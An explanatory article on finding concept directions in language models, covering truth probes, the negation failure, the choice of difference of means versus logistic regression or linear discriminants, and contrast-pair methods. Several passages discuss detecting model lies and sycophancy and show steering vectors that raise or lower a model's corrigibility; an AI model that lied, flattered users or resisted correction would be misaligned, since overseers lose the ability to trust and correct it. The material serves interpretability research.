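# Finding concept directions in language models that hold across contexts

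## What it means for a concept direction to hold across contexts

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and uses them to predict what comes next. A concept direction is a direction in the space of these numbers along which researchers can read or change one property of the text, such as whether a sentence is true or a review is favourable. To find a direction for truth, they collect the numbers for some true and some false sentences and look for the direction that best separates the two groups. But every set of examples has its own topic and sentence form, and the direction may reflect these as much as truth. It holds across contexts if it still separates true from false sentences when the topic or form changes.

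### Activations, probes and steering

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Each layer in a stack then updates every token's vector, using that vector and those of the tokens before it. The vector at one layer and one token is called an activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 320 activations, and anyone looking for a truth direction must choose among them.

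Most researchers take the last token of the sentence. Information flows only forward, so the activation at "The" in "The city of Toronto is in Canada." cannot depend on the country, while the activation at the full stop can depend on every word. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, checked where the relevant activations sit in an earlier Meta model, LLaMA-2-13B. They prompted it to label the Toronto sentence TRUE or FALSE and stored its activations. Then they ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", which makes the sentence false, and swapped in the stored activations one at a time. The swaps pushed the answer towards TRUE at the city name, at the end of the statement and at the very end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Marks and Tegmark settled on the end of the statement, since an activation there can carry information about the whole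 sentence and is not yet an output word. (In the largest LLaMA-2 model the pattern appeared for city sentences but not for Spanish translations.)

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately linear, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all are. The existence of a truth direction requires only the weak version. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

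The first of a direction's two uses is probing. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, and the list of weights is the direction. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test the probe on others. They report either accuracy, which depends on the chosen cut-off between "true" and "false", or AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the statements as well as it would with an AUROC near 1, but ranks the false ones above the true ones. Transfer is the probe's performance on data of a different kind from its training data.

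The other use is steering, in which researchers add a multiple of the direction to the model's activations as it runs and observe the output. Marks and Tegmark scale their truth direction so that adding it gives the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one, then test whether the model labels false statements TRUE. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) computed the direction that most promotes a given concept's words separately in each of eight neutral contexts. These directions kept only 10% to 40% of their alignment when used in another context. However, each was optimal for one particular activation, and a direction averaged over many examples could transfer better.

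### An additive model

A simple model separates what a direction owes to the concept from what it owes to the context:

activation = m(c) + y × (s + d(c)) + noise

Here c is the context, and y is the label, which is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. For example, "The city of Toronto is in Canada" has y = +1, and "The city of Toronto is in Japan" has y = −1.

The context average, m(c), is what all such sentences have in common whether true or false, such as being in English, concerning a city and ending in a full stop. The shared component, s, is the part of the difference between the two Toronto sentences that would also appear between a true and a false sentence about anything else. The context-specific component, d(c), is the part that goes with truth in this context but not in every context. Marks and Tegmark suggest a plausible candidate, which they call "close association",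 the sense in which "Beijing" and "China" belong together. Toronto is associated with Canada and not with Japan, so in plain city sentences association and truth agree. They disagree when "not" is added, because "The city of Toronto is not in Japan" is true even though Toronto and Japan are not closely associated. The noise is everything else, such as whatever distinguishes Toronto from Lagos.

The split needs a convention, because moving any fixed vector from s into every d(c) leaves the sum unchanged. A natural choice is to let s be the average over the contexts under study, so that the context-specific components average to zero. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) does much the same for words. It divides a word's representation into a grand mean, a part for the word, a part for its class (such as noun or verb) and a remainder for that word in that class. It estimates every part twice, on separate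 halves of the data, and counts only what the halves agree on, so that noise isn't mistaken for structure. For truth, *Social Priors* (2026) fits an additive estimator with a mean for each set of statements and a truth term whose sign depends on whether the set is affirmative or negated. What counts as shared always depends on which contexts are included, and s may shrink if a context is added in which the concept is represented differently.

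Data from a single context determine only the sum s + d(c), not s and d(c) separately. Suppose the only two contexts are affirmative and negated sentences, so that by the convention their context-specific components are d and −d. A probe built from the average true and average false affirmative sentence has the direction s + d. It scores true affirmative sentences above false ones by an average of 2|s + d|². On negated sentences, the average gap is 2(s + d)·(s − d) = 2(|s|² − |d|²).

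Suppose s and d are at right angles. If s has length 2 and d has length 1, the gap is 10 on affirmative statements and 6 on negated ones, so the probe transfers. If s has length 1 and d has length 2, the gaps are 10 and −6, so the probe ranks negated statements backwards. The two cases look identical on affirmative statements, so collecting more of them would not help tell the cases apart.

In an extreme case, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers only on the words and letter sequences of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without using a language model. For numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, such a classifier was right 99% of the time on sentences of the form "x is larger than y", but 0% of the time when tested on "x is smaller than y". Presumably it had learned that a sentence beginning with a number in the nineties is usually true, which works for the first template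 but gives the wrong answer for the second. So a probe with 99% accuracy on the first template might be detecting number words rather than truth.

Probes on actual activations also fit one dataset better than they carry over to others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on three datasets to predict whether a model answers correctly, not whether a given sentence is true. On a Llama model, the probes beat always guessing the more common label by 18.9 points within a dataset and by 15.2 points on the other datasets. Of the three models tested, a Gemma model had the largest average margin within datasets, but its average margin was negative on the other datasets.

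A concept direction can hold partially across contexts. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes for grammaticality work across different grammatical phenomena but are more accurate on the phenomenon they were trained on, by 14% on average at the critical region of the sentence and by about 7% at its final region. In the model's terms, both s and d(c) are present.

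### The negation failure of 2023

A test of truth classifiers revealed the problem. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained a small neural network to predict from a language model's activations whether a sentence was true, always training on five topics and testing on the sixth so that the classifier could not rely on the subject matter. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. Giving one of the models a few labelled examples and asking it directly whether a sentence was true did little better than guessing.

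That already tested transfer, and the classifiers passed. But only the topic changed, and almost all the sentences were affirmative. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifiers on LLaMA 30b, an older Meta model with 60 layers, and added a large set of sentences about capitals. They trained ten classifiers for each setting and kept the best. They then tested the classifiers on negated sentences from two of the topics, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

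| Test statements | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, after training that included negated companies | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated companies | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated companies, after training that included negated facts | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

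Five of the six classifiers trained only on the original sentences did worse than chance on negated ones. If "not" had merely shifted all the scores up or down, accuracy would have fallen towards 50% and stopped there. At 37%, a classifier must be ranking many true sentences below false ones. Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers were not linear, so they have no single direction to split into s and d(c), but the pattern is the one that the additive model predicts when the context-specific component outweighs the shared one. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably learned some other feature that goes along with truth in the training sentences. They compare this to an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the grass and the sand. (They also argue, on conceptual grounds, that better data could not fully solve the problem.)

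The second round of training is weaker evidence than the first. Training that included negated sentences removed the reversal but left accuracy not far above chance. However, in the run tested on negated facts, the 550 negated sentences about companies made up only about 3% of the training data. That data also included the affirmative version of every fact in the test, which may have lowered accuracy. Garg found that a classifier that used only wording, trained on affirmative city sentences, got only 35% of the negated ones right, because it had memorised which city and country pairs were labelled "true", and "not" flips the label.

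Later work suggests the failure is less general than it first appeared. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative city sentences at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on sentences of the same kind. Between layers 4 and 10, they ranked negated city sentences almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, but by the middle layers they worked well on negated sentences too. Transfer does not always improve with model size. Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes, trained on affirmative city sentences, scored 75% on negated ones in LLaMA-2-13B but only 37% in LLaMA-2-70B. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is universal*, attribute the failure to two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses under negation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the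 failure as a reason to prioritize transfer over accuracy on the training distribution when judging probes.

### What "truth" covers, and which contexts change

Truth was an attractive target because language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, and a reliable way to read truth from a model's internal states would let someone flag them. Azaria and Mitchell also had reason to expect models to represent truth, since whether a statement is true can help a model predict the text that follows. A likely continuation of "The sun orbits the Earth" is that this is an old misconception, while a likely continuation of "The Earth orbits the sun" is something about the other planets. Truth is also easier to separate from its confounds than most concepts, because experimenters can generate thousands of labelled sentences from a template and reverse a label by adding a single "not", which leaves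 nearly every other word in place.

"Truth" has a narrow meaning in most of this research. Marks and Tegmark restrict it to the factuality of simple, uncontroversial statements that a model is very likely to understand, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They exclude correct answers to questions ("What country is Paris in? France"), deception (such as insincere praise for a plan), and obedience to an instruction to answer wrongly.

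Such statements can separate truth from "likely to appear in text", but not from closely related concepts like "widely believed" or "uncontroversial". In LLaMA-2-70B, the probability of a plain city sentence correlates with its truth at 0.85, but the correlation is −0.63 for negated city sentences, because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. A probe that used only probability would do well on the plain sentences and badly on the negated ones.

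The smallest change of context is a new topic, such as moving from statements about cities to statements about the meanings of Spanish words. A larger change is a new sentence form, such as negating a statement or joining two with "and" or "or". Poulis and colleagues add statements whose truth takes several steps to work out, such as how many cities in a list are in Germany, or whether (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. They also vary the prompt by placing "Is the following correct?" before the statement. Other researchers add text around the statement. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions with and without such text in four models, and found that they were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle ones. Some tests use text even further from the training sentences, such as collections that nobody wrote for probing, where "Tomatoes are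 not actually a vegetable" counts as true, and conversations in which the model itself produces the lie.

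## Difference of means, logistic regression and linear discriminants

The three most common ways to calculate a truth direction from the activations of true and false sentences are the difference of means, logistic regression and the linear discriminant. They can give very different directions on the same data. With sentences from only one context, all three mix s with d(c). They handle the noise differently, which affects both how well a direction transfers and how well it steers.

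### What each method calculates

The difference of means is the average activation of the true sentences, μ₁, minus the average activation of the false ones, μ₀:

Δ = μ₁ − μ₀

The difference of means Δ, scaled to length 1, separates the two classes' average scores more than any other direction of that length. In the additive model, Δ equals 2(s + d(c)) apart from sampling error, because the context average cancels and the noise averages out. Δ doesn't account for how widely each class's sentences spread around their average, so the two classes may overlap heavily along it.

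Logistic regression models the probability that a sentence is true as σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w is the direction, b is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the w and b that minimise the average of this loss:

log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b)))

The loss is large for a sentence on the wrong side of the boundary and close to zero for one far out on the correct side. Each training step adds the activations of true sentences to w and subtracts those of false sentences, weighting each by the probability that the current probe gives to the wrong label. If w and b start at zero, all the weights are 1/2, so with equal numbers of true and false sentences the first step is along the difference of means. As training continues, the sentences that are hardest to classify contribute a growing share of each step.

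Activations have thousands of dimensions, while many probing datasets have only hundreds of sentences. For example, Marks and Tegmark use 354 negated statements about Spanish words. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, some direction would almost certainly separate these statements perfectly by label, even if the labels were random. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) makes the same point for any data with far more dimensions than examples.

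On separable data, the loss has no minimum, because lengthening a w that classifies every example correctly always lowers the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the meaningful solution is the direction w approaches as its length grows without limit. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that this is the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. Roughly, when w is long, an example's loss shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from the closest examples.

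Convergence is very slow, so a probe may still be some way from the limit when training stops. Researchers also usually add a penalty on the length of w. A very strong penalty keeps w close to zero and its direction close to the difference of means (if the classes are balanced), while a very weak one lets the direction approach the maximum-margin direction. Two papers that use logistic regression may therefore report quite different directions.

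The linear discriminant corrects the difference of means for the spread within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹Δ

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much each coordinate varies, and how each pair of coordinates varies together, among sentences with the same label. This w maximises the separation, which is the gap between the classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. Marks and Tegmark explain that if the space is rescaled so that the within-class variance is 1 in every direction, the discriminant is the difference of means in the new coordinates.

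If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the linear discriminant has the highest possible AUROC. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression with unlimited data gives the same direction in that case. So the two methods differ only because real datasets are small and their distributions are not exactly normal.

### Why a better probe can point away from truth

Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can miss the truth direction even when no other feature goes along with truth in the data. They imagine a second feature that is equally common among true and false statements, but whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Suppose the truth direction is (1, 0) and the second feature is formality, with direction (1, 1). A statement with truth value y and formality f then has this activation:

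y × (1, 0) + f × (1, 1) = (y + f, f)

The difference of means points along (1, 0), because f has the same average in both classes. But as a probe it gives the score y + f, so a formal false statement can score higher than an informal true one. The direction (1, −1) gives the score (y + f) − f = y, which classifies every statement correctly. If f ranges evenly from −2 to 2 in both classes, (1, −1) is also the maximum-margin direction, so logistic regression converges to it, 45 degrees away from the truth direction.

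The tilted direction is the better probe here but worse for steering. Since (1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), adding it to an activation makes the statement less formal as well as more true.

The tilt can also hurt transfer, because it depends on the noise in the training context. Suppose the class means differ by (1, 0), and within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The classes are 1 standard deviation apart along the difference of means. The discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.8).

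The second coordinate has the same average for true and false statements, so it can't be used on its own to tell them apart. But it predicts much of the noise in the first coordinate, and subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate removes that part. The variance of the score falls from 1 to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, so its standard deviation falls to 0.6 and the separation rises to 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67.

If the correlation is −0.8 in a new context, the same subtraction adds noise instead of removing it. The variance is 1 + 0.64 + 1.28 = 2.92 and the separation is 0.59, while the difference of means still has a separation of 1. The table shows both directions at several correlations, with the AUROC for normally distributed classes in brackets.

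| Correlation in the new context | Discriminant from the old context | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.67 (0.88) | 1.00 (0.76) |
| 0.4 | 1.00 (0.76) | 1.00 (0.76) |
| 0 | 0.78 (0.71) | 1.00 (0.76) |
| −0.8 | 0.59 (0.66) | 1.00 (0.76) |

In this example the correction helps as long as the correlation keeps more than half its original strength. A change in the correlation can't reverse the probe's ranking of true and false statements, but a change in the class means can. If the means differ by (1, 2) in the new context, the gap between the discriminant's average scores is 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so it tends to rank false statements above true ones. The gap for the difference of means is +1. The discriminant is vulnerable because it gives a large weight to a coordinate whose average was the same for true and false statements in training.

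### Filters and patterns

A filter is the set of weights that best reads a concept from the activations, and a pattern is the way activations differ when the concept changes. In the example with correlation 0.8, the filter is (1, −0.8) and the pattern is (1, 0).

The distinction comes from research on brain recordings, where people want to know which parts of the brain carry a signal. The weights of a decoder can mislead them. As *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains, a decoder may give weight to a source that carries no relevant signal, simply because it helps to cancel noise. Haufe and colleagues published a remedy in 2014, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses to find the cortical areas behind a speech decoder's output. The remedy is to multiply the filter by the covariance matrix of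 all the data, with both classes together:

pattern ∝ Σ_total × filter

Each number in the result is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. A coordinate that only cancels noise gets zero. In the example, with equal numbers of true and false statements, Σ_total has the rows (1.25, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Multiplying it by the probe's weights, (1, −0.8), gives (0.61, 0), which points along the truth direction.

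This works for any linear discriminant, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out. The total covariance is Σ + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, where p is the share of true examples, and so:

Σ_total Σ⁻¹Δ = (1 + p(1 − p) ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ) Δ

The bracket is a single number, so the pattern that belongs to the discriminant is always the difference of means.

The pattern is more direct evidence of a shared component than the filter, because it depends only on s + d(c), while the filter also depends on the noise in that context. The two contexts with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 have the same pattern, but their filters, (1, −0.8) and (1, 0.8), have a cosine of only 0.22. So even if logistic regression gives nearly perpendicular probes in two contexts, the model may represent truth the same way in both.

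### Probing and steering at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the best probe is also the best steering direction. Earlier studies had compared the difference of means with a trained probe as two fixed options. Sadeghi and Becker instead constructed a continuous family of directions between the difference of means and a regularised discriminant:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

The term λI adds λ to the variance of every coordinate. As λ grows, the covariance correction fades and w(λ) approaches Δ. In the worked example, λ = 1 gives the direction (1, −0.4), with a separation of 1.39 in the original context and 0.75 when the correlation reverses. Some regularisation is necessary in practice, because a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse. (For the same reason, the λ → 0 end of the family in this study is not the true discriminant. It is the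 part of Δ that lies outside all the variation within classes in the training data.)

Sadeghi and Becker used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, and ran their main tests at a layer about 44% of the way through each model. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, many of which are about common misconceptions. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. They calculated the directions on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half. To measure the effect of steering on truthfulness, they used the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used the change in the odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

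Researchers can always increase a direction's effect by adding more of it, but this also disturbs everything else the model does. To make the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each intervention changed the next-token probabilities on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, and compared all directions at strengths that gave the same small average change. This controls the disturbance on neutral text, though not necessarily on the task itself.

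In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best when λ was close to τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. The AUROC was then 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering was strongest when λ was 10 to 316 times τ, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. The contrast was greatest in Gemma, where the difference of means for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.596, barely better than chance, but steered about as strongly as the one in Qwen.

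The distinction between filters and patterns explains much of this. If only the part of the added vector along Δ affects the behaviour, then most of a vector at the probe end has no effect, because its direction has a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with Δ. The limit on side effects allows these vectors to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which is too little to compensate. A prediction based on this assumption correctly located the range of best steering directions in all six combinations.

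The separation between probing and steering held in 59 of the 60 combinations when Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten layers of each model for both concepts. In those 59, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were, though in four of them the ranges of near-best directions for steering and probing partly overlapped. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of the Llama model, where the difference of means did not steer at all.

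The exact direction that steers best is much less stable, particularly for sentiment. In the main test, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means. But the probes used the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the gain vanished in two models and shrank in the third. They also tried rotating activations towards the direction instead of adding it. The table shows the effect of the best intermediate direction, chosen on separate data, divided by that of the difference of means.

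| Concept | Model | Main test | Same texts | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.73 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.40 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 1.07 | 1.87 | 1.17 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 1.31 | 1.03 | not defined |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 1.56 | 1.31 | not defined |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.62 |

The 1.87 for Gemma is mostly due to the difference of means having a weaker effect in that test, where it fell from 0.56 to 0.19. The rotation results are also hard to compare, because for some directions rotation acted more strongly on the task texts than on the neutral ones. For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, rotation never reached the required side effect. An intermediate direction may be worth trying, but its advantage in one set-up is weak evidence of an advantage in another.

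The separation was less clear for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker labelled 4,000 factual questions by whether any of six attempts by the model was correct, and steered towards "unknown". Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. On the questions with varying answers, the best probe raised abstentions about as much as the difference of means did in Qwen and Gemma, but less in Llama (32 points, against 44 for the difference of means).

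Filters and patterns also need different treatment when researchers transfer them between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between models' activations on neutral text. A steering direction is a change in activation, so they mapped it from the source model to the target. A probe scores activations, so they mapped the target's activations back to the source and scored them there. The probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probe, while the differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. The probe kept more in 11 of 12 cases, but these percentages measure different things, and the count falls to 9 of 12 with a measure that doesn't level off near perfect performance. By criteria fixed in advance, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive.

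Each direction was tested on the dataset it came from, which is the main limitation in judging which directions hold across contexts. An AUROC of 0.96 on new TruthfulQA questions shows that the covariance correction helps with more data of the same kind, but not that it would still help if the topic or sentence form changed.

### Which estimator transfers better

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, trained about 1,500 linear probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and tested each probe on all the datasets. It compared each probe's accuracy with that of the best probe trained on the test dataset itself. Most methods did about equally well, but the linear discriminant did clearly worse. The best probe overall was a difference of means trained on questions about the categories of encyclopedia entries, which recovered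 92.8% of the achievable accuracy on average. Samuel Marks replied to the post that he had also found that the discriminant helps on data like the training data but generalises worse than the difference of means.

The worked example predicts this result, but the discriminant may have failed because it fitted chance patterns in the sample, rather than because the correlations changed between datasets. Each probe had only 400 training questions in a space of 5,120 dimensions, which is far too few to estimate the covariance well. The discriminant was the standard one from the scikit-learn library, which has no regularisation by default. A regularised version might have done better.

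Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) made a different choice in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They compared all three estimators on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, training each on one type of statement and testing it on others, such as definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. Logistic regression had the best average AUROC, using activations averaged over all tokens of the statement and a weak regularization penalty of 0.0001. This is good evidence because they selected the estimator for how well it transferred to other types of statement, not for its accuracy on the type it was trained on.

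It may not apply to larger changes of context, though. Most of the statements answered the same request, "Please tell me a fact", and most came from a single model. The noise may therefore have been similar across the types, in which case a covariance correction would carry over well. Ying and colleagues also used logistic regression to choose the five candidate layers, which may have given it an advantage over the other estimators. The penalty affected one of their findings as well as accuracy. In two Qwen models, post-training appeared to move sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the model's own earlier answer) away from other kinds of untruth only when the penalty was 1.

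Other results favour logistic regression in some settings. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) tested whether probes could read the correct answer when a fine-tuned model gave an untruthful one. The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs (inputs that differ only in the concept). It recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in training. In Marks and Tegmark's transfer tests, the difference of means did worse than logistic regression in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model but about as well in the two larger ones.

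*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) makes a stronger claim for the difference of means, that trained probes overfit to task-specific variation while mean differences capture only the component that tasks share. It reports an AUROC of 0.83 for transfer between truth and sycophancy in a Gemma model, compared with the roughly 0.6 that Ying and colleagues found in Llama models. But the two results differ in the model, the prompts and the part of activation space as well as the estimator. The general claim is also too strong, because a difference of means from one task contains all of that task's d(c), although it avoids a trained probe's extra dependence on the task's noise.

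### When to use each one

For steering, the difference of means is the best default. Sadeghi and Becker's results support it at nearly every layer they tested, and it had the largest effect in seven of the eight conditions in Marks and Tegmark's intervention experiments. A strongly regularised discriminant is a reasonable alternative if there is time to check it on the actual task.

A regularised discriminant or logistic regression is better than the difference of means for reading a concept in the same context as the training data, often by a wide margin. The discriminant's covariance correction also doesn't require labels, because replacing Σ with the total covariance changes only the length of Σ⁻¹Δ, not its direction. Someone with unlabelled sentences from a new context could therefore keep the old Δ and recalculate the covariance. This works only if the difference between the class means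 is the same in both contexts. In the worked example, it gives (1, 0.8) and restores the separation to 1.67.

If no data are available from the new context and all the labelled data come from one other context, the difference of means is the more cautious choice. With labels from several contexts, it is better to hold out whole contexts and test which estimator transfers to them, as Ying and colleagues did.

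The covariance correction can also help when a probe is trained on several contexts together. Suppose affirmative and negated sentences have s = (1, 0), d = (0, 2) and noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, and each context's average is subtracted. If three quarters of the sentences are affirmative, the difference of means is along (1, 1), because the positive and negative copies of d only partly cancel. On negated sentences, where the classes differ along (1, −2), this probe ranks false above true. But because the contexts disagree along the second coordinate, the variance of that coordinate in Σ is 4 instead of 1. The discriminant is therefore along (1, 0.25), and it ranks true above false on negated sentences. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, the copies of d would cancel completely and the difference of means would be along (1, 0) without any correction.

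## Contrast pairs and averaging over prompts

Data from one context can't separate the shared component s from the context-specific component d(c), so the choice of inputs to compare matters a lot. Subtracting within a contrast pair cancels what the two inputs have in common, and averaging the resulting vectors over many prompts or contexts cancels what varies between contexts. Neither technique removes a confound that accompanies the concept in every pair.

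### What subtraction within a pair cancels

Take the two Toronto sentences again, one ending in "Canada" and the other in "Japan". They share part of the noise, u, which comes from the city. The rest, e, belongs to one sentence only, such as whatever distinguishes Canada from Japan. The activations are:

true sentence: m(c) + u + s + d(c) + e₁

false sentence: m(c) + u − s − d(c) + e₀

Their difference is 2(s + d(c)) + (e₁ − e₀). The context average m(c) and the shared part u cancel exactly, but the context-specific component d(c) remains because it changes sign when the truth value changes.

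Averaging these differences over all the pairs gives the difference of means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out that the result therefore doesn't depend on how researchers pair the examples. Matching each true sentence with a different false one changes the individual differences but not their average.

The benefit comes from having the same cities in both groups. Suppose the city-specific part u has length 10 and a random direction for each city, while the signal 2s has length 2. With 100 true sentences about some cities and 100 false sentences about others, the difference between the group averages includes a city-specific remainder of length 10 × √(2/100) ≈ 1.4, about 70% of the signal's length. If both groups contain the same cities, the remainder is zero.

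### Contrastive activation addition

Contrastive activation addition makes a steering vector from many pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. For example, one question tells the model that its developers would like to make it speak less formally, and asks whether it consents. The method has four steps:

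1. Make two copies of each question. Add the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour to one copy and the other letter to the other copy.
2. Run the model on both copies and record the activation at the letter, at one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first, and average the differences over all the questions.
4. While the model writes a response, add a multiple of this average at every token after the user's prompt.

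In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or changes) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 on 50 new questions. Subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The vector for sycophancy had little effect, with a probability of 0.63 before steering, 0.60 after adding the vector and 0.56 after subtracting it.

Panickssery and colleagues argue that varying only the answer cancels other confounds, but the letter varies with the answer. Let ℓ be the activation at "A" minus the activation at "B". A pair's difference contains +ℓ if "A" is the answer that shows the behaviour and −ℓ if "B" is. If "A" shows the behaviour in a share p of the questions, the average contains (2p − 1)ℓ, which is zero when p is 0.5 but 0.2ℓ when p is 0.6.

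The letter part could easily be larger than the concept part. In plots of the two main directions of variation, the activations always separated by letter, but they separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that even when the training data balanced the letters, steering was unreliable partly because models are biased toward particular answer tokens.

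### Principal components of pair differences

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, replaced the average with the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. For truthfulness, they put each question and answer into a template ending "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is" and recorded the activation at the last token. They divided the examples into pairs (usually 5 to 128 pairs), subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to the same length and took the first principal component. This method needs labels only to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction means "true".

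The pairs can be random. The difference between two independent examples has twice the covariance of a single example, so random pairing gives the same direction as using no pairs. The method then finds whatever varies most among the activations, which is the concept only if the template makes it so. Zou and colleagues report that random pairs often work well enough, but that pairs that differ only in the concept can work better.

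For behaviours such as honesty, a pair consists of the same text used twice, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a dishonest one. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average difference. If every difference were "honest minus dishonest", this step would remove the concept and leave only the variation between pairs, so Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference. The average is then close to zero, and the concept adds 4|s|² to the variance along s.

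When labels are available, the average difference is still safer than the first principal component. If the answer letters add +ℓ to half of the differences and −ℓ to the other half, they add |ℓ|² to the variance along ℓ. The first principal component will therefore point along ℓ if ℓ is longer than 2s and at right angles to it, even though the letters are balanced and would cancel in the average.

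### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search also finds a direction without labels, but it uses the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turn a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two inputs, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". Let y be +1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is, and let 2k be the difference that the word itself makes. Leaving out d(c) and the unshared noise, the activations are:

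"Yes" version: m + u + k + ys

"No" version: m + u − k − ys

The choice of "Yes" or "No" probably affects the activations more than the truth of the answer does, so Burns and colleagues first subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. If "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often, this removes m and k, and the difference within a pair becomes 2ys.

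They then train a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true. Training minimises the average of this loss:

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

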